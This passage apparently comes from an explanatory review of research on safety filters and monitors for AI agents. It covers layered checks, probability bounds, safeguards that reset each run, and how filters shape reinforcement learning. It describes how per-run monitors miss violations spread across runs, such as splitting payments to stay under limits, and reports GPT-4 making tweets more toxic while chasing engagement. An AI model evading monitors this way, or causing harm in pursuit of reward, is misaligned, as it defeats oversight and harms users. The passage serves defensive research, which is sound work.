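By the same union bound, three layers that each work 99% of the time all work together at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are correlated. If each works only 60% of the time, the bound guarantees nothing. The exact probability that all three work is the probability that the first works, times the probability that the second works given that the first did, times the probability that the third works given that the first two did.

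The formulas are proved, but the probabilities they require are unknown. Bensalem and colleagues present no measured block rate or false-alarm rate, and they describe the bounds as a target for certification that is not yet usable in deployment. Standard statistics do not apply directly, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones. Every model update would also require new estimates of the probabilities.

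The argument for running the checks at different times is convincing, because checking a plan can't reveal which rooms will be closed later. The claim that three layers are *required* is weaker than it sounds, because a single program that ran all three checks at the right times would count as three layers.

### Why safe runs may not add up

Many agents now work through a long series of tasks without supervision. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that common safeguards reset with each run. If a safeguard fails in 5% of runs and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 50% after 14 runs.

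Assuming that failures are independent across runs may be too pessimistic. In one of the tests, an attack succeeded against an ordinary safeguard in 2.9% of 5-run sequences and 6.2% of both 10-run and 20-run sequences. If failures were independent, the 5-run rate would imply about 11% for 20-run sequences.

Even a safeguard that makes no mistakes within a run can miss violations that span several runs. For example, if an agent may spend up to $150 per run and $400 per month, five payments of $100 in separate runs in the same month each satisfy the first limit but together break the second. A safeguard that observes only one run at a time cannot detect this. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if everything a safeguard observes looks the same in harmful and harmless sequences, it will raise alarms equally often in both, however capable it is.

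The vehicle's filter avoids this problem because position and speed contain everything about past actions that matters for stopping. Wu and colleagues give agents something similar, a safety record that carries over from run to run. For any number of runs, they bound the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions by

B + m − 1 + m/q

B is a fixed budget for irreversible actions that rules or other evidence have marked as risky, and m is the maximum number of irreversible actions possible in one run. q is the minimum probability that a checking model detects a run containing an unauthorised action that the rules missed. If B = 3 and m = 2, the bound is 8 when q = 0.5 and 204 when q = 0.01. The part B + m − 1 follows from counting and holds whatever the models do, but the rest depends on an assumed value of q.

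In tests with five kinds of attack, the method cut the attacks' success rate from at least 88% to 0.1%, and the agent still completed 97% of its legitimate target tasks. Each kind of attack targeted a particular component of the defence, so the results are better evidence that the components work than that the method would stop unfamiliar attacks. The record can also be too strict because certain warnings never expire. In a test of this effect, the rate of full task completion fell to zero.

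### What the filter does to learning

In the wall example, the learner proposed 2 m/s² and the vehicle accelerated at 1.3 m/s². If the training data record the proposal as the action taken, a model fitted to them will underestimate the acceleration the engine produces for a given command by about a third. Wabersich and Zeilinger let the learner treat the filter and the vehicle as a single system whose input is the proposal. This is sound for training the policy, but the filter's own model has to be fitted to the action the vehicle carried out, so the log should include both the proposed and the executed action.

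Every proposal above 1.3 m/s² then has the same result, so training does not favor the safe ones among them over the dangerous ones, and the policy may never learn when to brake. When Wabersich and Zeilinger ran the pendulum's learning policy without the filter, it broke the limits. A developer could subtract a small penalty from the reward for each intervention, much as Cursor counted invalid tool calls as negative examples.

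Blocked actions also produce no data. An agent that learns under a ban on all pouring never waters a plant, so it cannot find out that the ban is too broad. Losing this data need not slow learning overall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every experiment, and usually better.

Harm that no rule mentions is harder to prevent. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that users cannot list every safety requirement when they set a task. In its experiment, GPT-4, by now an old model, repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic in 76% of cases. Rules about files and payments would not have stopped any of these revisions. Training could strengthen such behaviour, because the filter removes only the harmful options that its rules describe, and the reward still favours the other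 harmful options.

Even so, a fixed filter has an advantage over tests on checkpoints, because its guarantee does not depend on what the policy has learned. The vehicle stops before the wall whether the policy is good, random or trained on a faulty reward, if the model of the brakes is right and every command passes through the filter. A rule that requires confirmation for transfers outside the family works the same way if it catches every transfer and the list of relatives is correct. AgentSpec's 91% and ProbGuard's probabilities, however, depend on what a particular agent tends to do. A developer who retrains an agent every five hours can keep the same rule, but has to measure those rates again.
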